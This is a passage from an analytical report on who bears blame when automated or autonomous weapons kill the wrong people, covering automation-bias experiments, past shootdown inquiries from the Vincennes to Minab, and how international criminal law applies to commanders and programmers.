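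The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to measure how much the sergeant contributed to one death. Douer and Meyer describe an older model for single events, by Chockler and Halpern, in which a person's score is 1 ÷ (N + 1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's choice to decide the outcome. If the abort button worked and the sergeant didn't press it, N is 0 and he scores 1. If the radio link was down, one other thing would have had to be different, so N is 1 and he scores a half. This score is closer to what the investigator wants to know, but a half seems far too high for a man whose button could not have worked.

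### Experiments on automation bias

Operators who have the time and means to check a machine's output may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without adequate checking. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* attributes part of the danger to software presenting a statistical prediction as if it were as certain as an order. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement.

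The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 people were reminded that their mistakes could kill children, then took part in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. They said which symbol it had carried, heard a humanlike robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They didn't know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

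When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1% of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than guessing. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. People who thought the robot was intelligent changed their answers more often, and those who changed their answers had been less sure to begin with.

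Whether the participants were foolish to switch depends on what they had reason to believe. Someone who is right 72% of the time does better by switching when an adviser disagrees if the adviser is right more often than that and the two make their mistakes independently. The participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. An operator whose army has told him the software is 95% accurate is in a similar position, and much of the fault may lie with whoever gave him the figure.

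Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, and had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

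People who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after seeing the algorithm's advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That would be a problem for armies that give operators a two-day course, but the evidence is indirect. Switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and this measure counts all switches alike. The experiment also didn't train anyone, so people with a moderate background may differ from the others in ways besides their knowledge of AI.

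Three years later, in May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for a cadet and 18% for a civilian, after allowing for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but this made little difference to how often the civilians switched.

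Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45% of trials, but this figure is a doubtful measure of distrust. The trials seem to include cadets who had been right from the start and had no reason to switch. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all their rounds included advice, which suggests about 519 easier rounds with advice. The study counts nearly the same number, 516.

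Better evidence of distrust comes from serving personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a decision-support system that helps select military targets. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the software's advice reduced the aversion and made people evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. The Australian Army Research Centre also found, in realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, that people may not always give such software's output any weight.

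These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups had different evidence. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. An investigator should therefore expect the sergeant to have followed a red square on a map, and be more surprised if he ignored clear video of a harvester.

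### From civilians to soldiers

Simulations with civilians can show that ordinary people tend to defer to a machine in a given situation. They can also compare designs, for example by showing half the participants a red square and the other half live video. They can't measure the error rate of a trained crew. Holbrook and colleagues say they wanted people to feel the gravity of the decision and did not intend to reproduce how armies identify targets.

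The cadets did the task differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the public because the task was simple and they saw no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently. The difference doesn't prove that military training made the cadets more careful, since West Point selects its students and AI had become much more familiar by 2025. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit, and none of them was tired or under fire. Fear and exhaustion might make soldiers rely on the machine more than any student would, while knowing that real people will die might make them rely on it less.

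Most of these experiments also don't test the mistake that a supervisor of an autonomous weapon is likely to make. Participants received advice and then made a choice, whereas the supervisor's mistake is failing to stop the weapon after it has picked a target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act. They add that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the error was made by the senior officers who wrote the procedures.

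The simulator test described earlier, in which other certified operators fly the same mission, would measure the right mistake. But it wouldn't be enough to decide what the sergeant deserves, because common behaviour can still be careless.

### How observers divide the blame

The people who judge the sergeant bring their own tendencies to the judgment. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers. In this version, a general sends an aircraft to bomb a metal factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. All participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, each on a scale from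 1 to 7.

People held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale. In Japan alone, the average was too close to the middle to tell. People held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, but they still blamed him less than they blamed a human pilot for the same bombing. The average rating for the general and pilot together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so some of the blame that people would have placed on a human seems to have gone to the machine.

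Kneer and Christen cite a separate study in which superiors were punished less when they delegated a task to a machine than when they delegated it to a person, which should worry anyone who wants commanders to take care. But their own story has no operator supervising the aircraft, so it can't show how people would divide blame among a machine, a sergeant and a general. Participants could also give both parties a seven, so the ratings were not shares of a fixed total.

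### The moral crumple zone

When there is an operator, the blame may go to him instead of the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people behind it. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator was there and touched the controls, so reporters and officials look at him first.

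One of Elish's examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish acknowledges that a worker had left valves closed after a test and that the operators later shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. But nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed, and the operators had to infer one crucial water level from another tank, which misled them. Managers had ordered the valve tests done in a way that saved time and money, and had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. A presidential commission recommended better controls, but wrote that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

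Her cases are civilian, and two famous accidents are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show what to look for in an army's report. If the report has ten pages on the sergeant's six seconds and one line on the choice of a twelve-second warning, it probably started with the sergeant when it should have started with that choice.

A common reply is that operators who accept the role also accept its duties. A lifeguard can't excuse a drowning by saying that watching a pool is boring. Elish begins with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at least partly to blame, although the investigators also criticised how Uber supervised its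 drivers.

The reply is right about duties an operator can perform. By taking the job, the sergeant agreed to watch the screen, learn the controls and stop an attack when he could see that it was wrong. He didn't agree to be at fault for whatever the drone did, and taking the job didn't give him three more seconds to act. He may not have agreed even to those duties, since armies assign people to posts and punish them for leaving.

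Suppose the sergeant's captain had given him eight drones to supervise, and each needed a ten-second look every minute, so that he had to fit eighty seconds of watching into every sixty. The sergeant had a duty to say that he couldn't do it, and he deserves some blame if he kept quiet. If he said so and the captain ordered him to carry on, the captain should answer for the attack that nobody was watching.

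## How past investigations divided fault between machine and crew

The sergeant is invented, but real crews have killed the wrong people with highly automated weapons, and investigators have had to decide how much of the fault lay with the machine. In most of the well-documented cases, people made the final decision to fire, so the attacks weren't fully autonomous. These cases are still the closest precedents because investigators had to separate the machine's output from people's interpretation of it.

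### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The airliner did not answer their radio warnings, and about seven minutes after take-off Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

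The ship's Aegis combat system, which links a radar to computers and missiles, recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

| Shortly before launch | Recordings | Crew's accounts |
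|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a code in the mode that airliners use | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |

Data from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, supported the recordings. Fogarty then had to explain why a trained crew had believed the opposite of what its own equipment had detected.

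The military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends out a radio query and reads the code that an aircraft sends back. A sailor selected the airliner on his console as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. But the equipment did not follow the selected aircraft, so he had to manually move the point it queried, and it probably went on querying the airfield. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the equipment follow the selected aircraft, which suggests a design fault in the controls as well as a mistake by the sailor.

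The false descent is harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height, which appeared as a number on smaller displays, and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. One petty officer repeatedly called out that the plane was descending, and by the end he was yelling. Navy medical experts thought that, once convinced he was tracking an F-14, he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought he might have read out distances that others took for heights. Some of the crew's memories came from after the attack, since the 7,800 feet they recalled was roughly the airliner's height half a minute after the missiles hit it.

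Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the US Navy, gives another explanation. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner track 4474, then adopted the *Sides*'s number for it, 4131. The old number went to a distant American jet descending towards its carrier. According to Cox, when Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have used the old number, 4474. His timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew remembered. However, the system dropped the number about forty seconds later, which by Fogarty's reckoning was before the false altitudes began to reach Rogers. A mix-up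 could therefore have helped start the crew's mistake, but it can't explain why they kept making it.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. This rules out a malfunction but not a design fault. Fogarty also found that the Navy had designed its friend-or-foe identification tools mainly for the open ocean, whereas more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area. Some of the crew also had trouble with the controls. One sailor pressed the same request more than twenty times while the system waited for an officer, who kept pressing the wrong button, to complete a sequence of commands.

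Senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports that the aircraft was descending had caused the deaths. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the ship was in a gunfight and an unidentified aircraft was still approaching. Rogers had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes.

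The judgment of David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, is some evidence against Crowe's view. Carlson noticed that the aircraft was climbing and emitting no fighter radar signals, and concluded it was an airliner. His task was easier because he was not in a gunfight, but the data were good enough for a person to identify the aircraft correctly. Cox writes that Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture.

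Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by American personnel and held that Iran shared responsibility because it let the airliner fly near a battle. The Navy punished nobody, and Rogers later received the Legion of Merit. Crowe still admitted that "mistakes were made", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. When some of the findings leaked before publication, Time's headline, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, was a simpler verdict than the report's.

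Both versions start too late because they leave out the chase that preceded the shootdown. Cox writes that the *Vincennes* crossed into Iranian waters while chasing the gunboats, contrary to standing orders, and that officials at first kept this out of the public version of the inquiry. Crowe told reporters that the ship was in international waters, but later admitted that this was wrong. Without the chase, the crew might never have had to identify an airliner during a gunfight.

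### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two allied jets. On 22 March they hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two, according to FlightGlobal, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it.

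The Patriot system misclassified the aircraft in both shootdowns, labelling the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The crew facing the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their equipment queried the aircraft and got no reply, so they fired in self-defence.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that an RAF board of inquiry had found misidentification to be the immediate cause, but that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, and FlightGlobal reports that the failure had gone undetected. Important parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery had to operate "autonomously". Here this means that the crew was cut off from other units that might have recognised the Tornado, not that the weapon chose its targets without the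 crew. The board also found that the crew had been trained on threats in general, but too little on Iraq's own weapons or on spotting false alarms.

Before the inquiries reported, people argued about whose equipment had failed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol suspected a problem in how Patriot interpreted IFF signals. The newspaper also thought it unlikely that faulty transponders, which send the IFF replies, could explain three separate incidents. The Tornado's equipment had in fact failed, but the newspaper was right to doubt that this was the whole explanation.

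The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's whole performance in the war. It judged missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and one probably so. But the secure IFF mode that allied aircraft used had performed very poorly, as in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also found that batteries received little information from other air defence systems.

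The board's third criticism concerned the design. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when people would react too slowly. In this war, however, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 per missile. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations and one in a million led to a shootdown, two shootdowns would be expected. A system can therefore be very accurate per observation and still do badly overall. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, so by these figures nearly one in five of their targets was an ally.

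The system did the job its makers had in mind, but its automatic methods suited a different war, which is good evidence of a design fault. IFF equipment did malfunction, but it belonged to the Tornado that was shot down, not to the weapon. The board admitted that it often had too little data to determine exact causes.

Its summary recommends more operator control, better displays and new training, and proposes no punishment for the crews. More operator control would not prevent every mistake, since people on the *Vincennes* decided to fire and were wrong. UNIDIR adds that, in aviation, more autonomy has sometimes increased the operator's workload. An operator who has new powers to intervene but still only a minute to use them may not do much better.

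### A South African gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung out of line and fired into the soldiers beside it, killing nine and wounding fourteen. Either a fire-control computer or the crew could aim the gun, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon.

Within days an army spokesman said he assumed the problem was mechanical and the gun seemed to have jammed before it fired uncontrollably. Other press reports suggested a computer error, and headlines abroad referred to a "robot cannon". The defence writer Helmoed-Römer Heitman warned that investigators might never find the cause if it lay in the software.

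Early in 2008, South African newspapers reported that the army's inquiry had blamed a mechanical failure involving a small broken pin. Such a failure could do this much harm without any computer choosing a target, because the gun's two barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second. If the gun swings while a gunner is firing, it can fire many rounds before he reacts.

The mechanical explanation is better supported, because a broken pin is physical evidence and nobody has published comparable evidence of a software error. But outsiders have mostly had to rely on press accounts. A violent movement with some other cause could also break a pin, so an investigator would want to examine the fracture and the pins in other guns of the same type.

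Which explanation is right matters to everyone who still uses the gun. If a pin failed, an army can inspect and replace the pins, but if the software failed, every gun running the same program is suspect. Neither explanation on its own puts the gun crew at fault, and the widely reported accounts mention no punishment. Investigators would still have to ask whether the makers or mechanics could have found a weak pin earlier, and why so many people were standing where the gun could hit them.

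### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace to civilian flights. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault in the aircraft for three days, then admitted that the unit had fired on it by mistake.

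Iran's civil aviation authority gave its account in reports in 2020 and 2021. The crew of the unit's Russian-made Tor missile system had failed to realign its radar with north after moving to a new position, which left the system's directions wrong by 107 degrees. The operator saw the airliner, took it for a threat and tried to contact his command centre, but his message did not get through. He fired without permission, then fired again about 25 seconds later.

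A misaligned radar rotates the whole picture around the operator. With an error of 107 degrees, an aircraft due south of him would appear roughly west-north-west or east-north-east, depending on which way the radar was off. That could hide that the aircraft had come from the airport, but it would not change the aircraft's height, speed or distance from the radar. The operator should still have been able to see that it was climbing like an airliner, so the misalignment alone is a weak explanation for the mistake.

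By Iran's account, this was mainly misuse, because the crew skipped a required procedure and the operator fired without the approval he needed. A fuller inquiry would also examine whether the Tor system could have warned the crew about such a large error, for example by comparing the airliners on its display with known flight routes. If it could easily have done so, the designers share the fault.

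A forensic team working for the Canadian government disputed how Iran had divided the blame. In 2021 it reported finding no evidence of a planned attack on the airliner and concluded that the operator had probably decided to fire on his own. But it said he would not have been in that position without the incompetence and recklessness of more senior officials, who had left the airspace open and managed their air defences badly. The team had no access to the unit or its crew and relied partly on intelligence. Iran had access to both, but was investigating its own forces and had already given one false account.

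In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people. Iranian media reported sentences of thirteen years in prison for the commander of the missile system and one to three years for the others. Victims' families called the trial a sham and objected that the court had not tried the most senior commanders. Among these cases, this is the clearest example of the heaviest known punishment going to someone close to the weapon.

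### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, mostly children, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026).

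People select a Tomahawk's target, so it is not an autonomous weapon in this role. The dispute is about how the school became a target and what part decision-support software played. The UN mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school, which makes a malfunction in flight unlikely but doesn't show what the people who approved the target thought the building was.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report based on interviews with officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to that report, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline reduces that list to AI, its most striking item. Blaming AI alone could be convenient for the people who supplied the old imagery or cut the staff, just as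 blaming a sergeant would be.

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Palantir and the officials could both be right. Suppose an old database lists a building as a barracks, and the software correctly passes this entry to an officer, who approves it without asking for a newer picture. The software has met its specification, but people have relied on it too much. An investigator would then ask whether the screen showed the picture's age and whether anyone had considered making the software reject old entries. Like Fogarty's finding about Aegis, Palantir's reply would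 not rule out a design fault, even if no part of the software had failed.

The pace of the attacks also doesn't prove that the targets were checked carelessly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if fifty teams shared the work, each had 72 minutes per target, and some teams may have checked their targets weeks earlier. An investigator would need to know when somebody last reviewed the entry for the school and how long that review took.

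Even a software maker may not know what its product contributed to a strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in it. He also said that a human makes the final decision (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

The Pentagon has the records that could settle much of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, says that a separate investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress had demanded the findings. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still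 not released them by 26 November. Until it does, the main evidence of over-reliance on AI is what officials have told reporters about an unreleased document.

### The cases by class of failure

| Class that fits best | Case | What the machine did | What people did | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, probably mechanical | South African gun, 2007 | Swung out of line while firing | No clear error by the gun crew | None widely reported |
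| Misuse, on Iran's account | Flight 752, 2020 | Gave wrong directions because of the misaligned radar | Skipped the alignment and fired without permission | Ten convicted |
| Design fault, with a failed IFF set on the Tornado | Patriot, 2003 | Labelled aircraft as missiles | Trusted the labels and fired | None proposed by the Defense Science Board |
| People and machine misread each other, with design faults in the controls | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly, but also received a stray military code | Attached the code to the airliner and reported a false descent | None |
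| Unsettled | Minab, 2026 | Unclear; officials reportedly cite over-reliance on AI | Reportedly used outdated intelligence | Findings unreleased |

The table lists no within-tolerance errors. The Defense Science Board came close to describing one when it noted that even very unlikely failures will happen over millions of observations. But its summary gives no error rate that officials had accepted beforehand.

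In all three air defence cases, crews had little time to pick out a rare attacker among many harmless aircraft. Others had created those conditions by sending an open-ocean warship into a crowded gulf, deploying a Patriot battery before its radios arrived, and letting airliners take off from Tehran on a night when Iran expected an attack. An inquiry into the last few minutes will find many crew mistakes, because by then the crew is making nearly all the decisions.

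Investigators did not always blame the crew. Flight 752 comes closest to a moral crumple zone, in which operators take the blame for a system's failure, though the missile crew seems to have made serious errors of its own. Much of the official explanation for the *Vincennes* shootdown concerned the mental state of a few sailors, but the Navy punished none of them and Fogarty recommended changes to the equipment. The Defense Science Board's review of the Patriot system concentrated on equipment, training and organisation.

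The difference is probably due in part to the purpose of each inquiry. The Pentagon had asked the board what to fix, while the Iranian court had to decide whom to convict, and each was likely to find more of what it was looking for.

Early official statements were unreliable. American officials first described the Iranian airliner as an F-14, and Iran blamed a technical fault for the loss of Flight 752. Erfan writes that after Minab, President Trump publicly blamed Iran long before his own government's investigators had finished.

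### Limits of the evidence

These cases are well known partly because they are unusual. Several had good recordings, powerful governments that wanted answers, or victims whose deaths drew worldwide attention. The death of one farmer on a remote front might never lead to a published inquiry. Investigators also don't usually write a long report when an operator notices a machine's mistake and stops it in time, so famous disasters probably make human supervision look less effective than it is.

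Five cases are also too few for a reliable percentage. If they were a random sample and one was a malfunction, the true share of malfunctions could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. Because they are not a random sample, the uncertainty is even greater.

The cases also can't show that automation made wrong attacks more common, because people misidentify targets without it. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one incident, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A fair comparison would need the number of wrong attacks per engagement with and without automation, in similar conditions.

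The older inquiries may also make future ones look easier than they will be. Fogarty could prove that the crew was wrong about the airliner's height because other ships could check it. Investigators cannot check a trained network's target score in the same way. For the Zaporizhzhia drone, no one has published even a second-by-second record like the one Fogarty had in 1988.

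## Applying the law to individuals, states and manufacturers

An inquiry can establish why a weapon killed the wrong people without settling whether anyone committed a crime or who owes the families money. Courts apply different rules to individuals, states and companies, so a state may owe compensation for a strike even if no one committed a crime.

Suppose the howitzer drone destroys a bus on a country road and kills eleven civilians. A colonel authorised the flight and a sergeant launched the drone. The strike could have come about in three ways.

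In the hidden-fault version, everyone in the unit kept to the envelope. But engineers had tested the drone's camera on the traffic outside their factory, using a target list that included buses, and had left that list in the finished software. When the drone lost its satellite signal for a few seconds, it restarted with the test list. Nobody had tested losing the signal in flight, so nobody knew this could happen.

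In the ignored-limit version, the software is sound but the colonel launches through smoke. The envelope forbids this because, in smoke, the drone attacks one bus in ten. He knows the figure and expects four buses, so the chance that the drone attacks at least one is about 34% if the risks are independent. He launches anyway because he badly wants to destroy a howitzer.

In the deliberate version, the smoke, the road, the four buses and the drone's log are the same, but the colonel hopes the drone will hit a bus and frighten other families out of leaving the district.

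### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes, including intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, unless the statute provides otherwise, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge. He intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He has knowledge if he is aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events.

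The colonel in the deliberate version is guilty even though the drone would probably have missed the buses, just as a sniper's guilt doesn't depend on how difficult the shot was. But the prosecutor can't tell from the flight records whether he meant to hit the buses or a howitzer. To prove his intent, she needs his messages or a witness who heard him explain the order.

In the hidden-fault version nobody in the unit is guilty, because nobody meant to hit a bus or knew that the drone would.

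The colonel who ignored the limit is the difficult case, because ICC judges have read "will occur" to require virtual certainty, and 34% is far short of that. Over ten such flights, with four buses on the road each time, the chance of hitting at least one would rise to about 98.5%. A prosecutor could then argue that he was virtually certain his campaign would kill civilians, while his lawyer would answer that he was never close to certain about any one flight. Article 30 does not make clear whether judges should consider each flight or the whole campaign. Even if the prosecutor won that point, the colonel was aiming at howitzers, so she might have to charge him with a different crime, launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

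### Whether recklessness is enough

A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, which describes the colonel who ignored the limit. Whether recklessness makes him a war criminal is an old dispute. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin expect the unpredictability of autonomous weapons to reopen it (*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2022).

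Lawyers who think recklessness is enough can cite Additional Protocol I, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this word covers recklessness. They can also argue that a commander using an autonomous weapon is most likely to do wrong by taking a bad risk, so a law that punishes only those who want civilians dead will miss most of the commanders it ought to deter.

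Their opponents rely on the text of the Rome Statute, which uses the word "intentionally" and defines intent to exclude recklessness. They also argue that every commander who fires into an inhabited area knowingly risks civilian lives, and that the proportionality rule often allows that risk. A court that knows eleven people died might call any such risk reckless.

That last worry seems exaggerated, since recklessness covers only unjustified risks, and an envelope written beforehand helps a court judge which risks were unjustified. But the opponents have the better case on the text at the ICC, at least for this crime. Bo and colleagues identify two further gaps that would help the colonel: there is no agreed international definition of a war crime of indiscriminate attack, and failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime.

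A state can still punish him under its own law, for example for manslaughter or dereliction of duty, but the result can be much milder. In 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people in an attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Military investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced a criminal trial.

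### Mistake of fact

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant only if it means he lacked the state of mind the crime requires. A captain who fires on an airliner because he sincerely believes it is a fighter jet has not intentionally attacked civilians. The article's wording does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Many national systems excuse only a reasonable mistake, at least for some offences.

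The defence doesn't fit autonomous weapons well. The captain of the *Vincennes* held a false belief about a particular aircraft, but in the bus strike nobody had thought about the bus at all, so nobody held a false belief about it. The colonel believed only generally that the drone would attack nothing but howitzers, which was false but reasonable in the hidden-fault version. He hardly needs the defence, since the prosecutor can't show intent.

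The rule also protects commanders who don't know a weapon's limits. A colonel who never opened the envelope and sincerely thought the drone worked well in smoke would be less likely to be convicted at the ICC than a colleague who had read the figure of one bus in ten, even though he took his job less seriously. Some lawyers would treat a commander who deliberately avoided the document as if he had known its contents, but Article 30 probably doesn't allow this. An army can close much of this gap by making commanders acknowledge the drone's limits in writing before each flight.

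### Command responsibility

A military commander can be guilty of crimes she neither committed nor ordered. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes her criminally responsible if forces under her effective control commit crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished.

In the deliberate version, the general above the colonel could also be liable. Her legal position is serious if she saw his earlier messages proposing an attack on the evacuees and did nothing. She may also be liable if she learned the truth only afterwards and concealed it.

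The same rule does not apply one level down, with the drone as the colonel's subordinate, because it requires the subordinate to have committed a crime and a drone cannot form the intent a crime requires. This requirement also matters for the general in the ignored-limit version. If recklessness is not enough to convict the colonel, she is not liable under the rule, because there was no crime for her to prevent.

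The phrase "should have known" is also of limited help. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on autonomous cyber weapons, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) consider the argument that a commander who knows what a system can do should have known what it would do. They note that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected a similar argument in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The judges required information that put the superior on notice of offences, and held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. Article 28 sets a broader standard, so an ICC prosecutor could still make the argument. But a fast weapon may give its commander no warning before it does harm, and Malik and colleagues conclude that the doctrine makes the problem worse.

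### Programmers

In the hidden-fault version, eleven people died because engineers mistakenly left buses on the target list. Whether a court could convict the engineers depends partly on whether the law treats their mistake as the cause of the deaths, given the time and distance between the two.

Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, proposes a threshold for this. A programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and the risk must fall within what she calls the programmer's "functional obligations", the tasks the programmer was responsible for. Removing test data before delivery is plainly one of those tasks. It is harder to foresee that a lost satellite signal would bring the old list back, though a careful engineer might have asked what the drone loads when it restarts.

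Bo distinguishes bad algorithm design from bad data in self-driving cars. If a car fails to recognise an object because a programmer designed the algorithm poorly, the programmer could be criminally responsible. But if it fails because somebody else mislabelled the training pictures, the programmer arguably could not foresee the accident and did not control what the car did.

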